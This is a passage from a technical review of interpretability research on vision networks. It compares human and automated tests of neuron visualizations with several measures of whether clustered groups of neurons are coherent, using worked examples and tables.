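Both experiments used a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the forced-choice task on nine networks, with 767 neurons and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

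With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Visualizations helped less than photographs in every network where both were tested. The gap was smaller, though still large, for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its visualizations were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the finding that networks trained this way produce less noisy images.

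The team then made the question slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with somewhat less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy with photographs as references fell sharply, and accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance.

This is probably the most damaging result for using visualizations to understand a neuron's everyday behaviour, since by definition about 99% of photographs produce weaker activations than these. It also gives some practical support to Geirhos and colleagues' proof that a function's extremes need not reveal its other values. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak of very strong responses, which counts against the possibility that the weaker photographs excite the neuron for a different reason.

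### Why might photographs help more?

Participants may be more accurate with reference photographs because the test images are photographs too and can be matched by overall appearance. Borowski and colleagues considered this objection and replied that the aim is to explain how networks behave on natural images. That's a good reason to test people on photographs, but the lower accuracy with visualizations then shows only that they help people less in predicting responses to photographs. The visualizations may still contain as much information about the neuron.

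In the 2021 experiment, participants who saw photographs agreed with one another more than those who saw visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar.

The visualizations may also be part of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes them quite differently from photographs in most of its layers. Researchers also developed the standard recipe mainly on InceptionV1, so it may suit other networks less well. For the 2023 study, the team adjusted the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. Poor tuning can't fully explain the advantage of photographs, because they were also more helpful than visualizations on InceptionV1.

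A better visualization method might close the gap. Görgün and colleagues showed 58 people images made with VITAL and with older methods. When participants had to say what an image showed, their answers were closer in meaning to the correct class name for VITAL, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. Participants also rated VITAL's images of hidden neurons as closer to the photographs that excite those neurons. These tasks compared visualization methods with one another, so they don't show whether VITAL's images help people predict a neuron's responses as well as photographs do.

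### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore gave the same task to a program.

The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly exciting test photograph q<sub>+</sub>, the other one q<sub>−</sub>, and the two sets of reference images E<sub>+</sub> and E<sub>−</sub>. The program computes s(q, E), the average similarity between a test photograph and a set of references, and combines four of these averages:

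D = [s(q<sub>+</sub>, E<sub>+</sub>) − s(q<sub>+</sub>, E<sub>−</sub>)] − [s(q<sub>−</sub>, E<sub>+</sub>) − s(q<sub>−</sub>, E<sub>−</sub>)]

It then converts D into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−αD</sup>)

The neuron's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs. Suppose q<sub>+</sub> has a similarity of 0.60 to the exciting references and 0.30 to the others, while q<sub>−</sub> has 0.35 and 0.40. Then D = 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. Because D is positive, the program gives the right answer the higher probability, and α determines how much higher.

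The team set α using 5% of the neurons that people had already judged, and reported its value as 0.16. These similarities can't exceed 1, so D can't exceed 4, and multiplying D by 0.16 can't give a probability above 0.65. The paper reports scores of up to 0.99, so the program presumably divides D by 0.16 instead, which gives a probability of 0.90 in the example.

The program's scores agree closely with human accuracy. With photographs as references, the correlation is 0.80 for individual neurons and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. Only about 30 people judged each neuron, so human accuracy is uncertain, and the team estimate that even a perfect program would reach only about 0.82 for individual neurons. With visualizations as references, the correlation between network averages is 0.95. The paper gives no correlation for individual neurons with visualizations, although that figure matters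 most for judging a particular visualization. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an earlier program, based on an older similarity measure, that predicted people's choices less well.

The team also tested the program's predictions on neurons that people had not yet judged. For each of two networks, they picked the 42 such neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation was 0.85.

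The program only compares how images look, yet it predicts people's accuracy about as well as the data allow. This suggests that people may also solve much of the task by matching appearances, which doesn't require knowing what the neuron detects. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also scored above chance, apparently because its neurons respond to colour. Passing the test therefore shows that the images that most activate a neuron have something visible in common, but not that the network has learned a concept.

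### Getting the right answer by elimination

Participants can also succeed without learning anything from the images that excite the neuron. If the lowest-activating references all show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer. To measure how much this matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the highest-activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which should contain almost no information about what it detects.

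| Network | Accuracy with normal references | Accuracy with uninformative references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

ResNet-50 looks easier to interpret than the transformer on the original scores, but harder when the scores are measured against these baselines. The control used photographs, so it's unclear how much elimination helped people who saw visualizations.

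Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The analysis included 377 people and six vision transformers, and it covered features from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons.

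Participants were most confident about the features of a model named DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but they did worst on the clicking task with those features, and their descriptions of them agreed least. Participants saw a visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the experiment doesn't show what the visualization contributed.

### Can a vision-language model take the test?

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, could in principle replace the participants and also describe what a neuron detects. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel proposed this in 2024 as future work. Since then, nobody appears to have given such a model the forced-choice task with visualizations and compared its answers with people's.

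The nearest test used CLIP. Görgün and colleagues report that it recognized 67% of VITAL's images of ResNet-50's classes, 13% of MACO's, and 7% of those made with the standard Fourier method, compared with 69% of real photographs. People also preferred VITAL's images, but the main results give CLIP's accuracy and people's ratings separately, so they don't show whether CLIP and people agreed about individual images.

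In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, described what drives neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions. For more than 96% of the neurons, these pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs. This is a stricter test of a description than asking whether it sounds right. However, the model was given photographs, not optimized images, and the experiment didn't compare its descriptions with people's.

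### Groups of neurons

None of these experiments used visualizations of a group of neurons. The closest is *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), in which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared single neurons with weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. They tested 481 people on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using a version of the forced-choice task with photographs. People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the combinations, especially in deeper layers, so several neurons together can be easier to understand than one. But an algorithm chose the weights to isolate a pattern, whereas Hod and colleagues add up the absolute activations of every neuron in a cluster.

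No study appears to have tested people on visualizations of groups, so it is unknown whether a group's visualization score reflects how well people understand the group. The results for single neurons are a reason not to assume that it does. In the 2023 study, the team tried to make different networks' visualizations excite their neurons to a comparable degree, yet some networks' visualizations helped people significantly more than others'.

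The forced-choice task would need little change to test groups. Researchers could show people the optimized images for a cluster or a random group, then ask which of two photographs gives the higher total of absolute activations. If the score measures something people can understand, accuracy should rise with it and be higher for clusters than for random groups. The absolute values would make some questions confusing, because a photograph that strongly inhibits the group also gets a high total. Researchers could run a first version with DreamSim instead of human participants, which would require only reference images and photographs ranked by the group's response.

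## What other measures of a group's coherence exist, and what do they add?

A high visualization score means that some image can strongly excite a group of neurons. The same image might excite every other group just as much. The neurons might also have little in common in how they respond to photographs, or have quite different effects on the network's output. Researchers can measure each of these properties, although they developed most of the methods for single neurons, directions or the brain.

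### An image that excites one group and no other

Neuroscientists want to sort the neurons of the eye and brain into types by what they respond to. To do this, Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most Discriminative Stimuli for Functional Cell Type Clustering*, optimized images and short videos to excite one group of neurons while suppressing all the others. They couldn't run gradient ascent through living neurons, so they used a digital twin, an artificial network that predicts how each recorded neuron would respond.

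Their algorithm finds the groups and the stimuli together:

1. It assigns the neurons to a few groups at random.
2. For each group, it optimizes one stimulus to excite that group and no other.
3. It moves every neuron to the group whose stimulus excites it most.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no neuron changes group.
5. It tries splitting each group, and keeps the split if the average objective over all groups improves.

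Neurons in the eye look at different parts of the scene, so the digital twin centres the stimulus on the area that each neuron responds to. The objective for group c is

J<sub>c</sub> = ln [ exp(r<sub>c</sub>/τ) / ( (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(r<sub>k</sub>/τ) ) ]

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the average response of group k to the stimulus, K is the number of groups, and τ controls how heavily responses in the other groups count. Burg and colleagues set τ to 1.6. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r<sub>c</sub>/τ) gives

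J<sub>c</sub> = ln K − ln Σ<sub>k</sub> exp((r<sub>k</sub> − r<sub>c</sub>)/τ)

so only the differences between groups matter. Suppose there are two groups. An image that gives both an average response of 8 has J = 0. An image that gives the target group 5 and the other group 1 has J = 0.61, close to the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A plain sum over the target group would favour the first image.

The visualization score is such a sum, so it can't show whether a group is distinct. Imagine a layer with eight identical car detectors that a clustering algorithm has divided into two clusters of four. Both clusters are perfectly coherent and should easily score higher than random groups. But no image can excite one without exciting the other, so the algorithm has split a real group in half. Hod and colleagues describe an ideal modular network in which only one group performs any given sub-task. Unlike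 the visualization score, the contrastive objective tests this condition, at least in part.

Contrast alone doesn't guarantee coherence. A group that mixes car detectors with dog detectors could pass if no other group responds to cars or dogs, because a picture of a car next to a dog would excite only that group. The splitting step separates such mixtures. Suppose there are two groups, each with a stimulus that hardly excites the other, so the average objective is about 0.69. If one is the mixed group, splitting it gives three well-separated groups and raises the average to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the group instead consists of duplicates, each half gets only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and the third group gets 1.10. The average falls to 0.64, so the algorithm rejects the split.

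Splitting a group would also expose a car detector and a dog detector that share only a strong response to unnatural stripes, because a picture of a car would activate only the car detector. However, a group could still have an unnatural trigger that no other group shares. The stimulus that activates the group most might then look nothing like the ordinary inputs its neurons respond to.

Averaging removes the advantage of large groups, but one very responsive neuron can still dominate an average. For one of their datasets, Burg and colleagues therefore rescaled each neuron's predicted responses to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary stimuli.

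### Seven clusters against 17 known types

The mouse retina is a good test for the algorithm because biologists already know many of its cell types. Burg and colleagues used 2,448 retinal ganglion cells of 17 types. These neurons carry signals from the eye to the brain. A classifier assigned the type labels based on each cell's size and its responses to two standard test stimuli, so the labels are imperfect. Burg and colleagues optimized the videos on 80% of the cells and reported results for the other 20%.

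The algorithm found seven clusters, not counting those with fewer than ten cells. It mostly confused types with similar functions. For example, 93% of the cells in each of two types that respond quickly to brightening went to the same cluster, along with 38% of a third such type. Another cluster, whose stimulus contrasted two colours, corresponded closely to a single known type. A more mixed cluster consisted mainly of a type that light suppresses, but also contained cells that respond to brightening and cells that respond to dimming.

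Missing information explains much of the gap between seven and 17, since an optimized stimulus evidently can't reveal a distinction that the model doesn't represent. Some of the known types differ in whether they prefer movement in a particular direction. The digital twin captures this preference poorly, and none of the optimized videos contained significant sideways movement. When the team retrained the classifier without information about direction or cell size, its accuracy fell from 79% to 49%, and it confused many of the types that the algorithm had merged.

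Using a single stimulus per group is also a limitation. Some cells respond to both brightening and dimming, and one short video may not capture both responses. Cells that light suppresses might need a stimulus that minimizes their activity. Hod and colleagues use absolute values, which would count such suppression.

The groups were fairly stable across runs, though more so in some datasets than in others. Burg and colleagues compared runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two runs group the neurons identically and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The median was 0.67 across 11 comparison runs for the mouse retina and 0.96 across nine for 167 cells from a marmoset's retina. For V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, a second run scored 0.53 against the first. At 0.53 or 0.67, many neurons must have been grouped with different neurons from one run to the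 next, although Burg and colleagues call the results robust.

The algorithm assigns each neuron to the stimulus it responds to most, so a high value of the objective is also not independent evidence that the final groups are coherent. The mouse result is convincing because of the comparison with known cell types, but artificial networks rarely have a list of known types to compare against.

### Groups without boundaries

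Burg and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the neurons fall into distinct types. But they may vary continuously, as people do in height, and a clustering algorithm would return groups even then. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by adding a term to the training of digital twins that pulls the neurons into clusters. If distinct types exist, networks trained from different random starts should produce the same clusters.

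In the marmoset retina they did, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.96. In the primary visual cortex of mice, the team tried between 5 and 60 clusters. The added term roughly doubled the agreement between runs compared with ordinary clustering, but agreement didn't peak at any number of clusters, as it should if there were a true number of types. Strengthening the term further made the clusters look neater in plots, but the model predicted the neurons less well and agreement between runs stopped improving. The team concludes that these neurons probably form a continuum.

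A group of neurons can have a high visualization score even if it is an arbitrary slice of a continuum. For example, curve detectors that prefer similar angles would respond strongly to the same image wherever a clustering algorithm drew the boundaries between groups. A researcher could check whether the boundaries are arbitrary by repeating the clustering from different initializations and counting how often the same neurons end up together.

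### Checking a group's response in the human brain

A digital twin's predicted response may be wrong. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) optimized images for whole regions of the human visual cortex, then showed them to people in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity.

They started with fMRI recordings of people watching two hours of film clips. They ran the same clips through the image classifier Inception V3 and took about 78,000 activations per frame from 21 of its layers. From these they fitted a weighted sum that predicts the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. To make an image, they ran 2,500 steps of gradient ascent in the Fourier basis and maximized

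s(x) = (z − z̄) · f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations, z is the region's weights on a standard scale, and z̄ is the average of these weights over the five regions. The search therefore maximized, up to a constant factor, how far a region's predicted response exceeded the average of the five. Like Burg and colleagues' objective, this rewards what is distinctive about a group. If all five regions respond to high contrast, contrast by itself adds little to the objective.

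The images for a face-selective region contained recognizable parts of faces, and those for a scene-selective region resembled scenes, roughly as neuroscientists would expect. The team first tested images made for two individuals. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant for the face, body and scene regions in one person, but only for the face region in the other.

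They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Again, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant for the face and body regions and for V3, an early visual area, but not for the scene region. The sample is small, but the effect wasn't just due to quirks of one person's model.

A region's average response can rise even if only some of its voxels respond, so a map of individual voxels is more relevant evidence for coherence. In one person's cortex, voxels in the face, body and scene regions consistently responded most to the images for their own region. But each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, so the map can't show whether the individual neurons respond to related features.

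In an artificial network, a program can read a group's actual response to any image without a scanner. The nearest equivalent of testing new people would be to train a second network from a different random start, find the cluster most similar to the first network's, and check whether the first cluster's image also excites the second cluster. Hod and colleagues' repeated training runs would be enough to try this.

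### Do the photographs that excite a group look alike?

It's also possible to do without optimized images. If a neuron detects one feature, the photographs that excite it most should resemble one another. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* turns this into an interpretability index. For a direction u in activation space, the index is the average similarity between its M top-activating photographs:

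II(u) = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ<sub>j<k</sub> sim(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>)

The paper uses M = 5, which gives ten pairs. Its main similarity measure is LPIPS, which compares how a separate image network responds to two pictures. To test whether LPIPS matches human judgment, the researchers used it to answer the forced-choice questions that people had answered about neurons in a ResNet-50. Its agreement with people was modest in early layers, with an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and lower in later layers.

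The researchers also looked for directions with a higher index than single neurons. In an early layer with 256 neurons, they used K-means to group images by the pattern of activations they produced, and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than single neurons and directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. The same was true in recordings from monkey visual cortex.

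This is weaker support for coherent groups than it may seem, because K-means grouped the images, not the neurons, and each direction can give some weight to every neuron in the layer. Images near the centre of a cluster have similar activations by construction, so their resemblance isn't very surprising. The advantage over single neurons was largest when similarity was measured by average colour and smallest when it was measured by class labels. Untrained networks with random weights also showed a gap between neurons and K-means directions, so the gap by itself isn't evidence that a network has learned anything.

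A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the question of which neurons belong together. For every pair of neurons in a layer, the researchers put the two sets of activations on a common scale, added them, and computed

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Synergy is positive if the photographs that excite the sum of two neurons have more in common than those that excite either neuron alone. For example, one neuron might respond to cats and cars, and another to cats and boats. Only cats excite both, so the top photographs for the sum should all show cats. Most pairs had negative synergy, but a good fraction had positive. Correlated neurons tended to have slightly higher synergy, but some uncorrelated pairs also combined into a clear feature, and clustering by correlation could miss these pairs.

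A researcher could easily compute the index for one of Hod and colleagues' groups by ranking photographs by the group's summed absolute activation. If the top photographs for a high-scoring cluster had no more in common than those for random groups, the cluster's visualization score might come from an unnatural pattern. But the index doesn't solve the problem of a dominant neuron, which could make the top photographs look alike even if the rest of the group were unrelated.

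### Which measure of similarity?

The five photographs that excite a neuron most are a very small sample. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which uses every photograph in a large collection and gives more weight to pairs that both excite the neuron:

MS = Σ<sub>n≠m</sub> a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>m</sub>s<sub>nm</sub> / Σ<sub>n≠m</sub> a<sub>n</sub>a<sub>m</sub>

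Here a<sub>n</sub> is the neuron's activation on photograph n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s<sub>nm</sub> is the similarity of two photographs according to a separate image encoder. Suppose two pictures of parrots have activations of 1, a picture of a ruler has 0.1, and all other pictures have 0. If the similarity is 0.8 between the parrots and 0.05 between each parrot and the ruler, the score is (0.8 + 0.005 + 0.005) / 1.2 ≈ 0.68. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give nearly zero for any neuron that responds to few photographs, which doesn't fit the paper's reported scores of up to 1.00.)

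People's judgments mostly agree with the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 people compared the top photographs for two neurons and chose the set more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The score works much better for sparse autoencoder features than for ordinary neurons. In the vision-language model CLIP, the best ordinary neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored at least 0.57. This may be partly because ordinary neurons respond at least a little to most photographs, which gives pairs of unrelated photographs a lot of weight. A group's summed absolute activation is also rarely near zero, so most of Hod and colleagues' groups would probably score low whether or not they are coherent.

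The score also depends on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between photographs was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2, and 0.52 with CLIP. MonoSemanticity scores were also lowest with DINOv3 and highest with CLIP, so a score of 0.5 would be high for DINOv3 but unremarkable for CLIP. Comparing a cluster with random groups under the same encoder would correct for much of this difference.

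Filus and Pokuciński's own measure represents each photograph by the set of autoencoder features active on it, so it needs no separate encoder. It compares two photographs by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. If one photograph activates "wing", "beak" and "feather", and another activates "wing", "beak" and "water", the result is 2/4 = 0.5. A feature's score is the average over pairs of photographs that activate it.

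With DINOv3, this measure correlated strongly with the MonoSemanticity score, above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders. But a shared setting also raises the measure, so a feature that responds to several unrelated things could score well if they usually appear in similar scenes.

### Neurons that respond alike and neurons that act alike

All these measures judge neurons by what excites them. One could also judge them by what they do to the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* calls the two approaches upstream and downstream, and compares four similarity measures of each kind. A typical upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations over a set of inputs. A typical downstream measure is

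S<sub>ij</sub> = | (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> (∂y<sub>k</sub>/∂h<sub>i</sub>) · (∂y<sub>k</sub>/∂h<sub>j</sub>) |

Here N is the number of inputs x, h<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron i, and y<sub>k</sub> is the network's score for class k. Each derivative is the change in a class score when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Take three neurons in a network that recognizes cars and trucks:

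| Neuron | Responds to | Effect on car score | Effect on truck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wheels | 2 | 0 |
| B | Wheels | 0 | 2 |
| C | Windows | 2 | 0 |

A and B respond identically, but their downstream similarity is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. A and C respond to different things, but their downstream similarity is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. An upstream measure therefore groups A with B, and a downstream measure groups A with C.

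The researchers trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, discarded 21 that were inaccurate, and used each of the eight measures to cluster the neurons in every hidden layer of the rest. The upstream measures generally agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures. But upstream measures agreed little with downstream ones, although the researchers had expected all eight to agree in practice. Untrained networks showed the same divide, and training narrowed it only slightly.

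These were fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it isn't obvious that recognizing digits breaks down into sub-tasks. Still, the result makes it less puzzling that Hod and colleagues' clusters in VGG-16 had high visualization scores, even though deleting a cluster harmed performance more evenly across classes than deleting a random group did. The visualization score is an upstream measure and the effect of a deletion is downstream, so there is no strong reason to expect them to match.

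The same experiments bear on the suspicion that many of Hod and colleagues' clusters contain near-duplicates. Dropout made the layers much more clusterable, especially by upstream measures, but hardly changed the number of clusters. The paper attributes this to dropout making the neurons in each cluster behave like copies of one another, which it says has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. Hod and colleagues found their largest visualization scores, relative to random groups, in networks trained with dropout.

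### Networks trained to have separate clusters

Instead of looking for groups in a finished network, one can train the network to have them. Golechha and colleagues measure separation by the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

C = Σ<sub>i,j in the same cluster</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>² / Σ<sub>i,j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>²

The four-neuron network that illustrated the n-cut has weights of 4 inside the clusters and 1 between them, so its C is 32/34 ≈ 0.94. Only 80% of its unsquared weight is inside the clusters. C is higher because squaring emphasizes large weights, which makes it more striking that C reached only 0.6 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

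The team therefore rewarded a high C during training. They divided the neurons into four arbitrary clusters in advance and let the network adapt to those boundaries as it trained. To see what a cluster does, they switched it off, or switched off all the others. A cluster is sufficient for recognizing trucks, for example, if the network can still recognize them using only that cluster, and necessary if the network fails when only that cluster is off.

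In a network trained on CIFAR-10 to form separate clusters of neurons, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But groups of neurons in an ordinary network also specialized in particular classes, so training for separation had not added specialization. In Gemma, a language model trained further on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized, with or without the reward for separation. For about 80% of the test examples, no single cluster in the version of GPT-2 trained for separation could give the right answer.

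Separation did make the networks simpler in another way. An automated method removed every connection that a CIFAR-10 network didn't need for a given class. The part that remained was on average 61% larger in ordinary networks than in those with separate clusters. Only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters link one cluster to another, so losing those links can't explain the difference by itself.

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reported that the clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The later version still finds that the circuits are smaller, but concludes that the clusters are no more specialized than clusters in ordinary networks. The change illustrates why a group that looks specialized needs a comparison group.

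The team didn't use activation maximization to judge the clusters, but it would be worth trying. They set the cluster boundaries before training, so a cluster can't score well just because an algorithm gathered the most responsive neurons into it. Training might still make some clusters more responsive than others.

### The measures side by side

Results from some of these measures could contradict a high visualization score, while others measure a different property. The table also includes lesions, which Hod and colleagues used alongside the score.

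| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses | What would count against a high visualization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most discriminative stimuli | Gradients, and other groups to compare with | Whether an image excites one group and not the others | Unnatural triggers that only one group has | The group splits into parts that different images excite |
| Response in another brain or network | A scanner, or a second trained network | Whether an image works beyond the model that produced it | Differences among neurons within the group | The image excites the matching group no more than other images do |
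| Interpretability index | Photographs and a similarity measure | Whether the top photographs look alike | Weaker responses, and the influence of one dominant neuron | The top photographs are no more alike than those for random groups |
| MonoSemanticity score | Many photographs and an image encoder | Whether photographs look alike in proportion to how strongly they excite the target | Coherence in neurons that respond a little to everything | A score no higher than for random groups, if the neurons respond to few photographs |
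| Overlap of active features | A sparse autoencoder | Whether photographs that excite a feature have other features in common | The difference between a shared feature and a shared setting | Little overlap among the photographs that excite the group |
| Upstream similarity | Activations on ordinary inputs | Whether neurons respond alike | What the neurons do to the output | The neurons' responses to photographs are unrelated |
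| Downstream similarity | Gradients of the output | Whether neurons affect the output alike | What excites the neurons | Nothing, since neurons that respond alike can have different effects |
| Lesions, or switching groups on and off | Labelled test data | Whether the network needs the group, and for which classes | Functions that other neurons can take over | Nothing directly, though a group that no class depends on is less interesting |
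| Share of weight inside clusters | Only the weights | Whether a group is isolated in the wiring | What the group responds to or does | Nothing, since a coherent group can have many outside connections |
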